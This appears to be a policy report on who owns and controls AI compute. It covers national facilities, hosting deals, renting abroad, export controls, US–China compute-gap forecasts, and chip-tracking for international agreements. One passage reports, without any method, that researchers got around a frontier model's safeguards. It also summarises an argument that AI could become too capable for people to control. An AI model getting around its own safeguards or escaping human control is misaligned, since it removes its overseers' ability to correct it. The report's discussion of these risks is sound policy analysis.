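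An earlier Epoch AI count, from May 2025, gave the United States about three-quarters of the world's cluster performance and China 15%. It covered only known clusters, an estimated 10–20% of the world total. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* relies on this data when it says that the two countries have 90% of the compute for frontier AI. The customs count suggests that their combined share is about 82%.

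Researchers at the University of Oxford counted places instead of chips. They searched the websites of nine American, Chinese and European cloud companies for "cloud regions", which are groups of large, connected data centres. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of the 225 regions they found had AI chips. These were in 33 countries, of which 24 had chips suitable for training models. The Decoder gives the same regions by operator:

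| | AI cloud regions located there | AI cloud regions its companies run |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 26 | 87 |
| China | 22 | 39 |
| European Union (operators: all Europe) | 27 | 6 |
| Elsewhere | 57 | – |

The EU has the most regions with AI chips, because the survey counts a region with a few hundred chips the same as one with 100,000. American companies run two-thirds of the regions, including at least 61 outside the United States. The survey is most useful for showing where the large cloud companies offer no AI chips. Brazil was the only country in South America with such a region, and South Africa was the only one in Africa. Universities and local providers on both continents may have chips, but the survey doesn't cover them.

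The OECD now updates this work with automated searches, but it still cannot tell how many chips each site has. It rates each site by the best chip available there and puts Nvidia's A100, from 2020, in the same top category as the B300. It also does not yet cover Oracle or CoreWeave, two large providers of AI compute.

Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its location. The five American hyperscalers alone own 71% of the world's AI compute, about as much as is located in the United States. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examined 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States, using public information up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of their total value, and 56% of the value of projects with a reported AI purpose. Companies from the host country operated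 11% of the total value. For another 36%, the researchers could not identify an operator. If the unknown operators resemble the known ones, the American share of the total value would be about three-quarters.

Nobody has a comparable count of how AI compute is used, because cloud companies do not publish how much each customer rents. Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably does not go to the leading developers, so even a country with many chips may use few of them to develop advanced models.

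### Buying chips for a national facility

A government that wants compute under its own control can buy the chips or pay local companies to do so. India's shared pool had about 38,000 AI chips by late 2025, mostly in data centres that private companies own, and government subsidies brought the average price for researchers and start-ups down to about 65 rupees (less than $1) an hour. In 2025 the European Commission proposed €20 billion for up to five "gigafactories" (very large data centres) with about 100,000 AI chips each.

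Most national projects are far smaller. CNAS tracks 185 government-backed AI projects, and countries outside the ten largest spenders rarely have disclosed totals above a few hundred million dollars. France paid €25 million to add 112 AMD chips to a public supercomputer. The University of Cape Town has a grant of about $4.2 million for a facility that should serve 100 users in its first year.

A small national cluster can still train a useful model. In South Korea, a group led by SK Telecom trained a 519-billion-parameter model in about 73 days, starting with 1,024 Nvidia H200 chips and later using 1,536. The leading developers' clusters are tens of times as large.

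Once a national facility is running, it is hard for foreigners to shut down. Nvidia could withhold software updates and support, which would make new models harder to run, but the chips would keep working. The government also controls the site and usually the power supply. A country is more vulnerable when it orders its next chips, because the US government could require a licence and few countries could find an alternative. Nvidia supplies at least 45% of the infrastructure projects in CNAS's index, and the true share may be higher because some projects do not name their supplier.

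If the world's compute keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, a facility that has 1% of it today and loses access to new chips would have less than 0.1% in two years.

### Hosting foreign companies' data centres

Malaysia has obtained far more chips than India by letting foreign companies bring them in. In the first four months of 2025 it imported $6.45 billion of GPUs, the type of processor that includes most AI chips, according to Notebookcheck. That was 32% more than in all of 2024. At $40,000 per chip, including a share of the server, $6.45 billion would buy about 160,000 chips.

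Part of the boom comes from Chinese companies renting chips. National Law Review (2026) notes that demand for chips rose in neighbouring countries as it fell in China. Mondaq's *Post-Recission* describes a case in which a Chinese company's engineers reportedly took 80 terabytes of training data to Malaysia to train models there and bring them home. Malaysia gained investment from such business, but its own developers did not necessarily gain any compute.

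The Malaysian government can stop a data centre by cutting off its electricity or withdrawing its permits, but it has much less ability to make the operator serve Malaysian customers. Since July 2025 it has required permits to send American AI chips out of the country, and in November 2026 its trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA (2026).

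A foreign company that runs a local data centre can stop the service at any time, and its own government can order it to. Richardson and colleagues point out that American and Chinese law can oblige companies to hand over data wherever they store it. A local data centre therefore gives the host country some control without excluding foreign governments.

### A deal between governments

The United Arab Emirates negotiated its access directly with the US government. In May 2025 the two governments announced a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned power supply of 5 gigawatts, and Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the country import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. In return, the UAE promised to invest in American data centres. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department gave its first large approval to an Emirati company, allowing G42, a technology company based in Abu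 Dhabi, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. American companies such as Microsoft have separate licences for their own data centres in the UAE.

The UAE and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the government AI investment in CNAS's index, but the index combines announced plans with money already spent. It also lists a cloud service that Oracle runs for the Abu Dhabi government at $3.54 billion, which would be almost $900,000 for each of the service's little over 4,000 Nvidia chips. That sum equals the 13 billion dirhams Abu Dhabi budgeted for its whole 2025–2027 digital strategy, so most of it probably pays for other things.

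A deal with Washington gives a country more chips than it could otherwise get, but leaves it exposed if Washington delays licences or changes the terms. Oracle, an American company, has day-to-day control of the Abu Dhabi cloud, although the cloud is in the UAE and serves the government there. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could also slow data centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

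### Renting from abroad

Renting chips requires no factory, power station or large loan. A developer that needs 1,000 chips for three months would pay about $6.5 million to rent them at $3 per chip-hour, compared with $40 million to buy them.

Chinese companies are the best-documented example of renting compute on a large scale. ChinaTalk estimates that they rent the equivalent of 1.2 million H100s abroad, about a third of the compute they could use to train the most advanced models. The estimate is rough. In April 2026 ChinaTalk attributed more than a third of all of China's compute to renting, and by November a new model had lowered this to a fifth.

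Anyone who rents compute can lose access within a day, and changing providers may not help, because three American companies have two-thirds of the world cloud market, according to *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026). These companies now sell "sovereign" cloud services with a promise to keep European customers' data in the EU, but they could still stop the service.

The routes differ most in who can stop chips that are already running:

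| Route | Who can block new chips | Who can stop running chips |
|---|---|---|
| National facility | US government, chip suppliers | The country itself |
| Foreign data centres | US government, the operator | The operator, its government, the host country |
| Government deal | US government | Whoever runs the site, and the host country |
| Renting abroad | The provider or its government | The provider or its government |

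Brookings (2026) advises countries to accept some dependence and reduce the risk by using several suppliers and partners. This works better for cloud contracts than for chips. A country can rent from an American, a French and a Japanese company, but all three probably use Nvidia processors made in Taiwan.

### Losing access to the models

Most people use advanced AI models that run on machines the developer owns or rents, so a government can cut off their access without restricting chips. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign national. The order covered foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic could not quickly tell which users were foreign, so it disabled both models for everyone.

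The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Officials were worried about the models' hacking abilities. On 26 June the government exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring worldwide access to Fable 5 the next day. At first the company could offer Mythos 5 only to American organisations, but it said it would work with the government to include foreign partners.

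The June order was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. Woodward and Rogoyski add that US authorities had not usually treated a foreigner's use of American online software as an export. BIS has since repealed the Diffusion Rule's controls on model weights, but the US can still issue such orders because the June one was a letter to one company under the 2018 export control law, which is still in force.

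Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that access to frontier models is a privilege that the producing country can withdraw within days, even from allies. The episode supports this, but American customers lost the models too, which gave the government a strong reason to settle the matter quickly. If developers learn to sort users by nationality, a future order could leave Americans unaffected and last longer.

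Open models protect countries against losing access because nobody can withdraw a downloaded copy, but they still need hardware. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the parameters alone fill the memory of 20 H200s, which even a small national facility could provide.

Open models also lag behind closed ones. In a joint British and American government test that month, Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. The testers had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary users might have seen a smaller difference. Developers may also decide not to release later versions openly. Of the 25 national model projects that told CNAS which existing model they built on, 14 used Meta's Llama, so they depend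 on Meta for any successor.

### Countries that no rule excludes

For most poor countries, the price of compute is a greater obstacle than export law. In May, CNAS (2026) described chip production as a binding constraint on the growth of AI compute and warned that rising costs could price out researchers even in the United States. According to IFP, suppliers of advanced wafers, packaging and high-bandwidth memory had far more orders than they could fill in 2026, and some customers offered twice the regular price.

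Price increases hurt public programmes with fixed budgets most. If a chip with its share of a server costs $40,000, a government with $100 million can buy 2,500, but only 1,250 if the price doubles before parliament approves the budget. Hyperscalers can raise their budgets or sign contracts years ahead, while small buyers have little to offer suppliers in return for a place in the queue. Annual spending on AI infrastructure is approaching $1 trillion, according to Epoch AI, so a national programme of $300 million is about 0.03% of the total.

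The memory shortage is particularly hard to avoid. A country could in principle order processors from a smaller designer than Nvidia, but that designer needs HBM from the same three companies. The shortage also affects cheaper machines. Tom's Hardware's *US trade deficit hits a record $1.2 trillion* reported in early 2026 that prices of ordinary memory, storage and graphics cards were rising quickly as stocks fell. A university that builds a small AI cluster from such parts therefore pays more because of demand from unrelated data centres.

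Borrowing costs add to the difference. A company that borrows $1 billion for five years at 6% interest repays about $237 million a year. At 15%, which is not unusual in poorer countries, it repays $298 million, or 26% more for the same chips. The company also has to earn enough dollars, since suppliers rarely accept local currency.

The chips also need electricity. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts once its server and cooling are included, so 100,000 of them need 140 megawatts day and night. Cape Town's planned facility will have solar panels with a peak output of 180 kilowatts, enough for about 130 such chips in full sun. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) argues that regions with weak grids, little water or poor network connections face barriers to AI whatever software they have. Countries that rent chips elsewhere don't have to supply the power, but they still have to pay to use the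 chips.

Some private investors are trying to fill the gap. The Zimbabwean businessman Strive Masiyiwa is leading a $500 million project to build five data centres in Africa, but TechRepublic's *Global Divide* predicts it will meet only a fraction of demand. Larger plans are mostly in richer countries. The Federal Reserve (2026) finds that notable expansions are planned in Asia and the Middle East, while the United States keeps its lead.

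### What the November 2026 rule changes for five countries

In Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, the new licence requirement exempts American companies, which favours hosting their data centres over building nationally owned ones. Microsoft can expand its data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian company or ministry that wants the same chips has to apply and wait. The rule does not ban nationally owned data centres, but the risk of being refused a licence will make it harder for buyers to borrow money or secure a place in the queue for chips. American companies will probably own a larger share of the compute in these countries as a result.

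Malaysia may also lose part of the demand that attracted data centres, because Chinese companies can no longer rent large amounts of compute there without a licence. Local developers could benefit if operators lower prices to fill the empty capacity, but while compute is scarce, operators will probably find other foreign customers.

Brazil is the only South American country where the Oxford survey found AI chips in a large public cloud. It pledged $4 billion for AI, and any chips that a Brazilian organisation buys with this money will need US government approval.

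A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that the Commerce Secretary may add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or a White House adviser. The US government also plans to watch for countries that tolerate evasion and could respond with import restrictions. India and other countries with national programmes therefore have a reason to police chip resale even though the new licence requirement does not apply to them.

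### Would a national chip factory help?

Building a chip factory would not give most countries AI compute. The leading AI chip designers use 3 nm or 5 nm wafers, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*. New chip plants such as those in Dresden and Gujarat will supply none of these.

A leading-edge chip factory would cost about $28 billion before it made anything. The same money would buy 700,000 AI chips at $40,000 each, if suppliers had that many. The factory would still depend on foreign machines.

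Chip production alone does little to determine who has compute. South Korea and Taiwan dominate advanced chips and HBM, yet most of the finished processors go to the United States. Even SK Telecom, which belongs to the same business group as the HBM maker SK Hynix, trained its model on Nvidia's H200s.

Taiwan and South Korea have bargaining power because the United States would hurt its own AI companies if it cut off TSMC or SK Hynix. The United States therefore has a strong reason to keep supplying both countries with processors. A newcomer could gain similar protection only by making something that others cannot easily replace, and chips from a 28 nm factory are easy to replace. A country that mainly wants compute for its researchers and companies will get more of it by spending on chips, electricity and rental contracts than by building a factory.

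## Estimates of the future gap in compute between the United States and China

The compute gap between the United States and China is the ratio of the compute available to US developers to that available to Chinese developers. The US government uses export controls largely to keep this ratio high, so forecasts of the gap can help compare policies before their results are known.

### How forecasters calculate the gap

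Forecasters convert every chip into H100-equivalents and add up the compute available to Chinese companies from each source:

chips already in China − retirements + domestic output + legal imports + smuggled chips + capacity rented abroad

Retirements are chips that have failed or been replaced. Unlike the other items, rented capacity does not accumulate, and it drops to zero when the contracts end.

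Suppose, with invented figures, that China starts the year with 2 million H100-equivalents, retires 0.1 million, makes 1 million, imports 0.2 million legally and 0.3 million illegally, and rents 1.2 million abroad. Its developers can then use 4.6 million. If the United States has 30 million, the gap is a factor of 6.5. If enforcement ended all imports, smuggling and renting, Chinese developers would have 2.9 million and the gap would be a factor of more than 10.

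Even China's present stock of AI compute is uncertain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total. The total would be about 1.6 million under its low estimate for smuggling and about 2.9 million under its high estimate.

Errors in estimates of the starting stock of chips matter less in forecasts for later years. If the world's compute keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, today's chips will provide less than 3% of the total in three years. A forecast for 2030 therefore depends mostly on how many chips each country will obtain from 2028 onwards.

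### Rhodium Group's scenarios

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, compares two American policies. Under a "transactional" approach, President Trump lets Chinese companies rent AI compute through American hyperscalers. Under strict enforcement, the government closes off remote access and smuggling and withdraws permission to sell H200s to China. The research firm combines each policy with a slow and a fast expansion of Chinese chip production:

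| US policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030, slow Chinese expansion | Gap in 2030, fast Chinese expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | Rises from 6 to 12 | 17 | 5 |

In the 2030 results, a gap of 17 means that Chinese companies have 6% as much compute as the United States, a gap of 5 means 20%, and a gap of 3 means 33%. If the US stock is the same in every case, strict enforcement lowers China's figure by 13 or 14 percentage points, and slow instead of fast chip production lowers it by about as much. These numbers are approximate because the published ratios are rounded. By 2030, the performance of Chinese chipmakers would therefore matter about as much as all the American measures together.

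Under strict enforcement, China has few sources of compute other than domestic production, so its total depends mainly on how fast that production expands. Fast expansion more than triples Chinese compute in this scenario.

Rhodium Group counts American compute by location and Chinese compute by use, so chips that a Chinese company rents in Virginia count toward both countries' totals. In the transactional scenario, much of the Chinese compute would be on machines that American companies could switch off. A gap of 5 in that scenario would therefore leave China in a weaker position than the same gap would if China were using its own chips.

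Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent mix of the two policies, because the White House fears Chinese retaliation and its advisers keep gaining and losing influence. In November Trump pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive. According to WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, Congress is still investigating the suspected diversion of Nvidia's chips to China.

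### Other projections

Epoch AI is more pessimistic about Chinese production. It expects Huawei's output to stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei uses only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM should shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese factories expand. But its advantage in performance per gigabyte should grow from nearly threefold to ninefold, so its total advantage would be about 200-fold in 2026 and 100-fold in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable HBM as China made in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

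These figures are hard to reconcile with Rhodium Group's. If the United States keeps receiving about three-quarters of the world's AI compute and Nvidia keeps producing about 60% of it, a lasting 17-fold gap would require a Chinese supply equal to about 7% of Nvidia's output, and a fivefold gap would require about 25%. Unless Chinese chip designers other than Huawei add substantially to the supply, or production rises sharply in 2029 and 2030, even Rhodium Group's slow expansion scenario looks optimistic for China.

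ChinaTalk measures the effect of the November 2026 remote access rule in months of delay. If Chinese companies reach a given amount of compute in June instead of March, the delay is three months. In its model, the delay by the end of 2028 grows by a little over a month for every 10 percentage points of China's rented compute that the rule stops. Its headline estimate of six months therefore corresponds to stopping roughly half of the rented compute.

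The largest uncertainty in that model is how much the rule will stop. Three sites in Johor, Malaysia, have about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants, and this concentration should make enforcement easier. But DayOne, which runs two of the sites, gets 69% of its revenue from a short-video company that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance. If BIS interpreted the exemption for recommender systems broadly, much of this capacity could be exempt.

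US export licensing decisions can affect Chinese companies' access to compute as much as a year of Chinese chip production. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, but BIS returned the applications without acting on them. Those chips would have roughly doubled the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad and provided more compute than all the chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026.

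National totals also don't show how much compute a single developer can use. IFP estimates that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, including what the Chinese developers rent. This ratio is larger than Rhodium Group's 6 or 7 because it compares developers rather than countries. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* points out that China could compensate by concentrating its chips in one project. If the United States had 12 times China's compute but its largest project used 15% of it, while China's used 60%, the American project would have only three times as much compute as the Chinese one. There is little sign of such concentration so far. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee.

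### What a compute gap means for capability

Chinese models are much closer to American ones than the compute gap might suggest. Epoch AI finds that they have trailed by four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the current lag at six and a half months. These comparisons use release dates, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months because American companies often use their best models internally before releasing them.

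IFP estimates that a 16-fold advantage in compute should, by itself, produce a lead of about 13 months. Chinese developers make up about half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. They can also adopt published methods and buy training data more cheaply once it is a few months old.

If each step in capability requires a constant multiple of compute, the estimate implies that each doubling of the gap adds about three and a quarter months to the lead, before accounting for distillation. This is because a gap of 16 is four doublings, and 13 months ÷ 4 is 3.25. Strict enforcement would add that much in 2027 by raising the gap from 6 to 12. The difference between Rhodium Group's gaps of 5 and 17 in 2030 amounts to nearly six months. These leads are meaningful in a fast-moving field, but they are much smaller than one would expect from the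 ratios.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has contributed more than compute to recent gains in capability. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. If an H100 sustains 40% of its top 16-bit speed, 30,000 of them could perform 10²⁶ operations in a little over three months. Chinese companies have far more chips than this, so the gap in compute does not prevent them from training such a model.

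But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Developers need it to test ideas, generate training data and serve customers, and a company with more chips can test more ideas. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* similarly argues that export controls affect a whole AI industry more than any single training run. If compute helps American developers discover better algorithms, it contributes to their lead even when their final training runs are small, though the lead shrinks again when those algorithms spread.

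Early reports suggest that losing rented compute would hurt some Chinese developers. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* cites a person familiar with Moonshot's operations, who said the time between the company's major releases could grow from about six months to over a year if it lost all its overseas compute. Analysts expect Huawei's systems to fill part of the shortage by 2027.

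American companies are also making distillation harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences reduced the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the defences last, the same compute gap will give American companies a longer lead.

### Would a larger lead let developers slow down?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the United States to deny China advanced chips so that American developers can slow down without losing their lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that AI has begun to speed up its own development and could become too capable for people to control. He thinks an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk. But a developer whose rival is a month behind would fall behind if it spent six months on safety tests.

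Amodei asked the US government not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. His company, Anthropic, would also benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors. But Fist, Khan and colleagues make a similar case in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, arguing that a longer lead would give the United States more time to manage risks and more influence in negotiations.

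The projections support the premise that denial widens the gap, at least for the next few years, but they give less support to the idea that it would gain enough time. Even a 16-fold gap with no distillation implies a lead of only about 13 months. If China continued at full speed, a one-year pause would use up nearly all of that lead, and a two-year pause would last longer than the lead itself.

China might not continue at full speed, though. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese developers would have fewer new models to learn from if American companies held theirs back. American developers could also give up a lot of compute without losing their whole lead. By the rule above, giving up half would shorten that lead by about three months, while doubling the compute gap through stricter controls would lengthen it by only about three months.

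American companies might not slow down even with a lead over China, because they also compete with one another. Amodei's plan therefore includes coordination among companies in democratic countries, and some of that coordination would need government help. Trump has dismissed calls for his government to slow AI development as part of a "SICK conspiracy", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

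The last step in Amodei's plan is coordination with China and other authoritarian governments. China's foreign ministry responded to his essay by criticising "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Denying China chips might give it a reason to negotiate, but it could also convince Beijing that any proposed slowdown is meant to keep China behind. The compute projections do not show which effect would be stronger.

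### Would sales keep China dependent?

Huang argues that American chips should be the global standard and that the United States is making a grave mistake by leaving the Chinese market to local rivals, according to Telegraph India's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang wins US chip sales reversal, boosts AI dominance*. If Chinese developers build their software around Nvidia's chips, Huawei will have fewer customers and the United States can threaten to cut off supplies later, though Huang's company would also profit from the sales.

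Castro (2026), a think tank researcher, writes in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* that the export controls convinced Chinese companies and officials that they had to become self-sufficient. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that leaving cloud access open lets the US government see what Chinese companies are doing and preserves its power to restrict them later.

In Rhodium Group's scenarios with slow chip production, Chinese companies would have compute equal to 20% of the US stock under the transactional policy and 6% under strict enforcement. About 70% of their compute under the transactional policy would come from sources that strict enforcement would remove. With fast production, the proportion would be about 40%. The American government could cut off rented compute immediately, but chips that Chinese companies had already bought would keep working.

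This leverage works only if China accepts dependence on American chips, but Beijing has restricted H200 imports even though the United States allows them. When the United States reopened sales of the weaker H20 in 2025, the Chinese technology commentator Zhang Guobin told AFP that companies would stay focused on domestic chips because American policy changed so abruptly, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it has Trump administration green light to sell China*. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, told The Cipher Brief that it was unrealistic to keep China dependent indefinitely. Castro also acknowledges that Chinese agencies often oppose a return to American suppliers. If so, new sales may do little to slow China's chip industry.

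The projections cannot show whether strict enforcement speeds up Chinese production, because Rhodium Group combines each production path with each policy. If Chinese production expanded quickly under strict enforcement and slowly under the transactional policy, the projected gap in 2030 would be 5 under either policy. Strict enforcement would produce a larger gap before 2030, but afterwards China would have a much stronger chip industry and the United States would have less power to restrict it.

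Whether the near-term compute gap matters more than China's later ability to manufacture chips depends partly on how soon AI can improve itself without human help. If that happens in 2027 and gives the first developer a decisive advantage, the gap that year matters most and China has little time to expand its chip production. If the effects build up over a decade, China's manufacturing ability after 2030 matters more.

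The two sides could also agree on restricting chipmaking equipment, since the United States could do so while selling or renting chips to China. James Sanders, a researcher at CNAS, told The Cipher Brief that enforcing the equipment controls is the most important way to stop China from building an AI chip industry that could outcompete America's. In Rhodium Group's terms, successful enforcement would make slow Chinese production more likely under either policy. But China could retaliate by restricting rare earths, and NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* describes this threat as the main constraint on American policy.

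### Chip supply and international agreements on AI

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI development, each would want to check that the other was complying. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favours tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, because few companies can make advanced chips.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) describe how inspectors could track AI chips under an international agreement. Countries would declare their existing chips when they joined. Inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory through packaging to a monitored data centre, and governments would halt production at any factory that inspectors could not track. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this feasible today because TSMC, ASML and three makers of high-bandwidth memory control essential steps,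 and nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips.

Undeclared chips are harder to find. Satellites can reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but they may miss smaller ones. Epoch AI could trace only 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners. Smuggling makes this problem worse, but open renting by Chinese companies does not, because the rented chips stay in data centres whose operators are known.

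Concentrated supply also gives countries a reason to join an international agreement on AI regulation. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that only countries whose AI regulation meets an international standard should be allowed to import advanced chips, and compares this with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The AI supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one. Many of its steps have only one to three companies, while each of the goods controlled by nuclear suppliers has between six and 59 manufacturers.

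An independent Chinese chip industry would weaken this system even if its factories were well known. Inspectors could follow TSMC's chips with the cooperation of Taiwan and its partners, but they would need Beijing's permission to enter SMIC's factories. Foreign chips would be a weaker incentive for China, and other countries could avoid the conditions attached to them by buying from Chinese companies. Huawei has already bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government, according to NDTV.

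This would matter even if China did not catch up with the United States. In Rhodium Group's scenario with the largest gap, China's stock of compute would be 6% of America's, still far more than the 30,000 H100s in the training example above. Better algorithms may also reduce the compute needed to build a dangerous model. An agreement would therefore need China's cooperation in all of Rhodium Group's scenarios, though the Chinese government would have less reason to cooperate if it no longer needed foreign chips.
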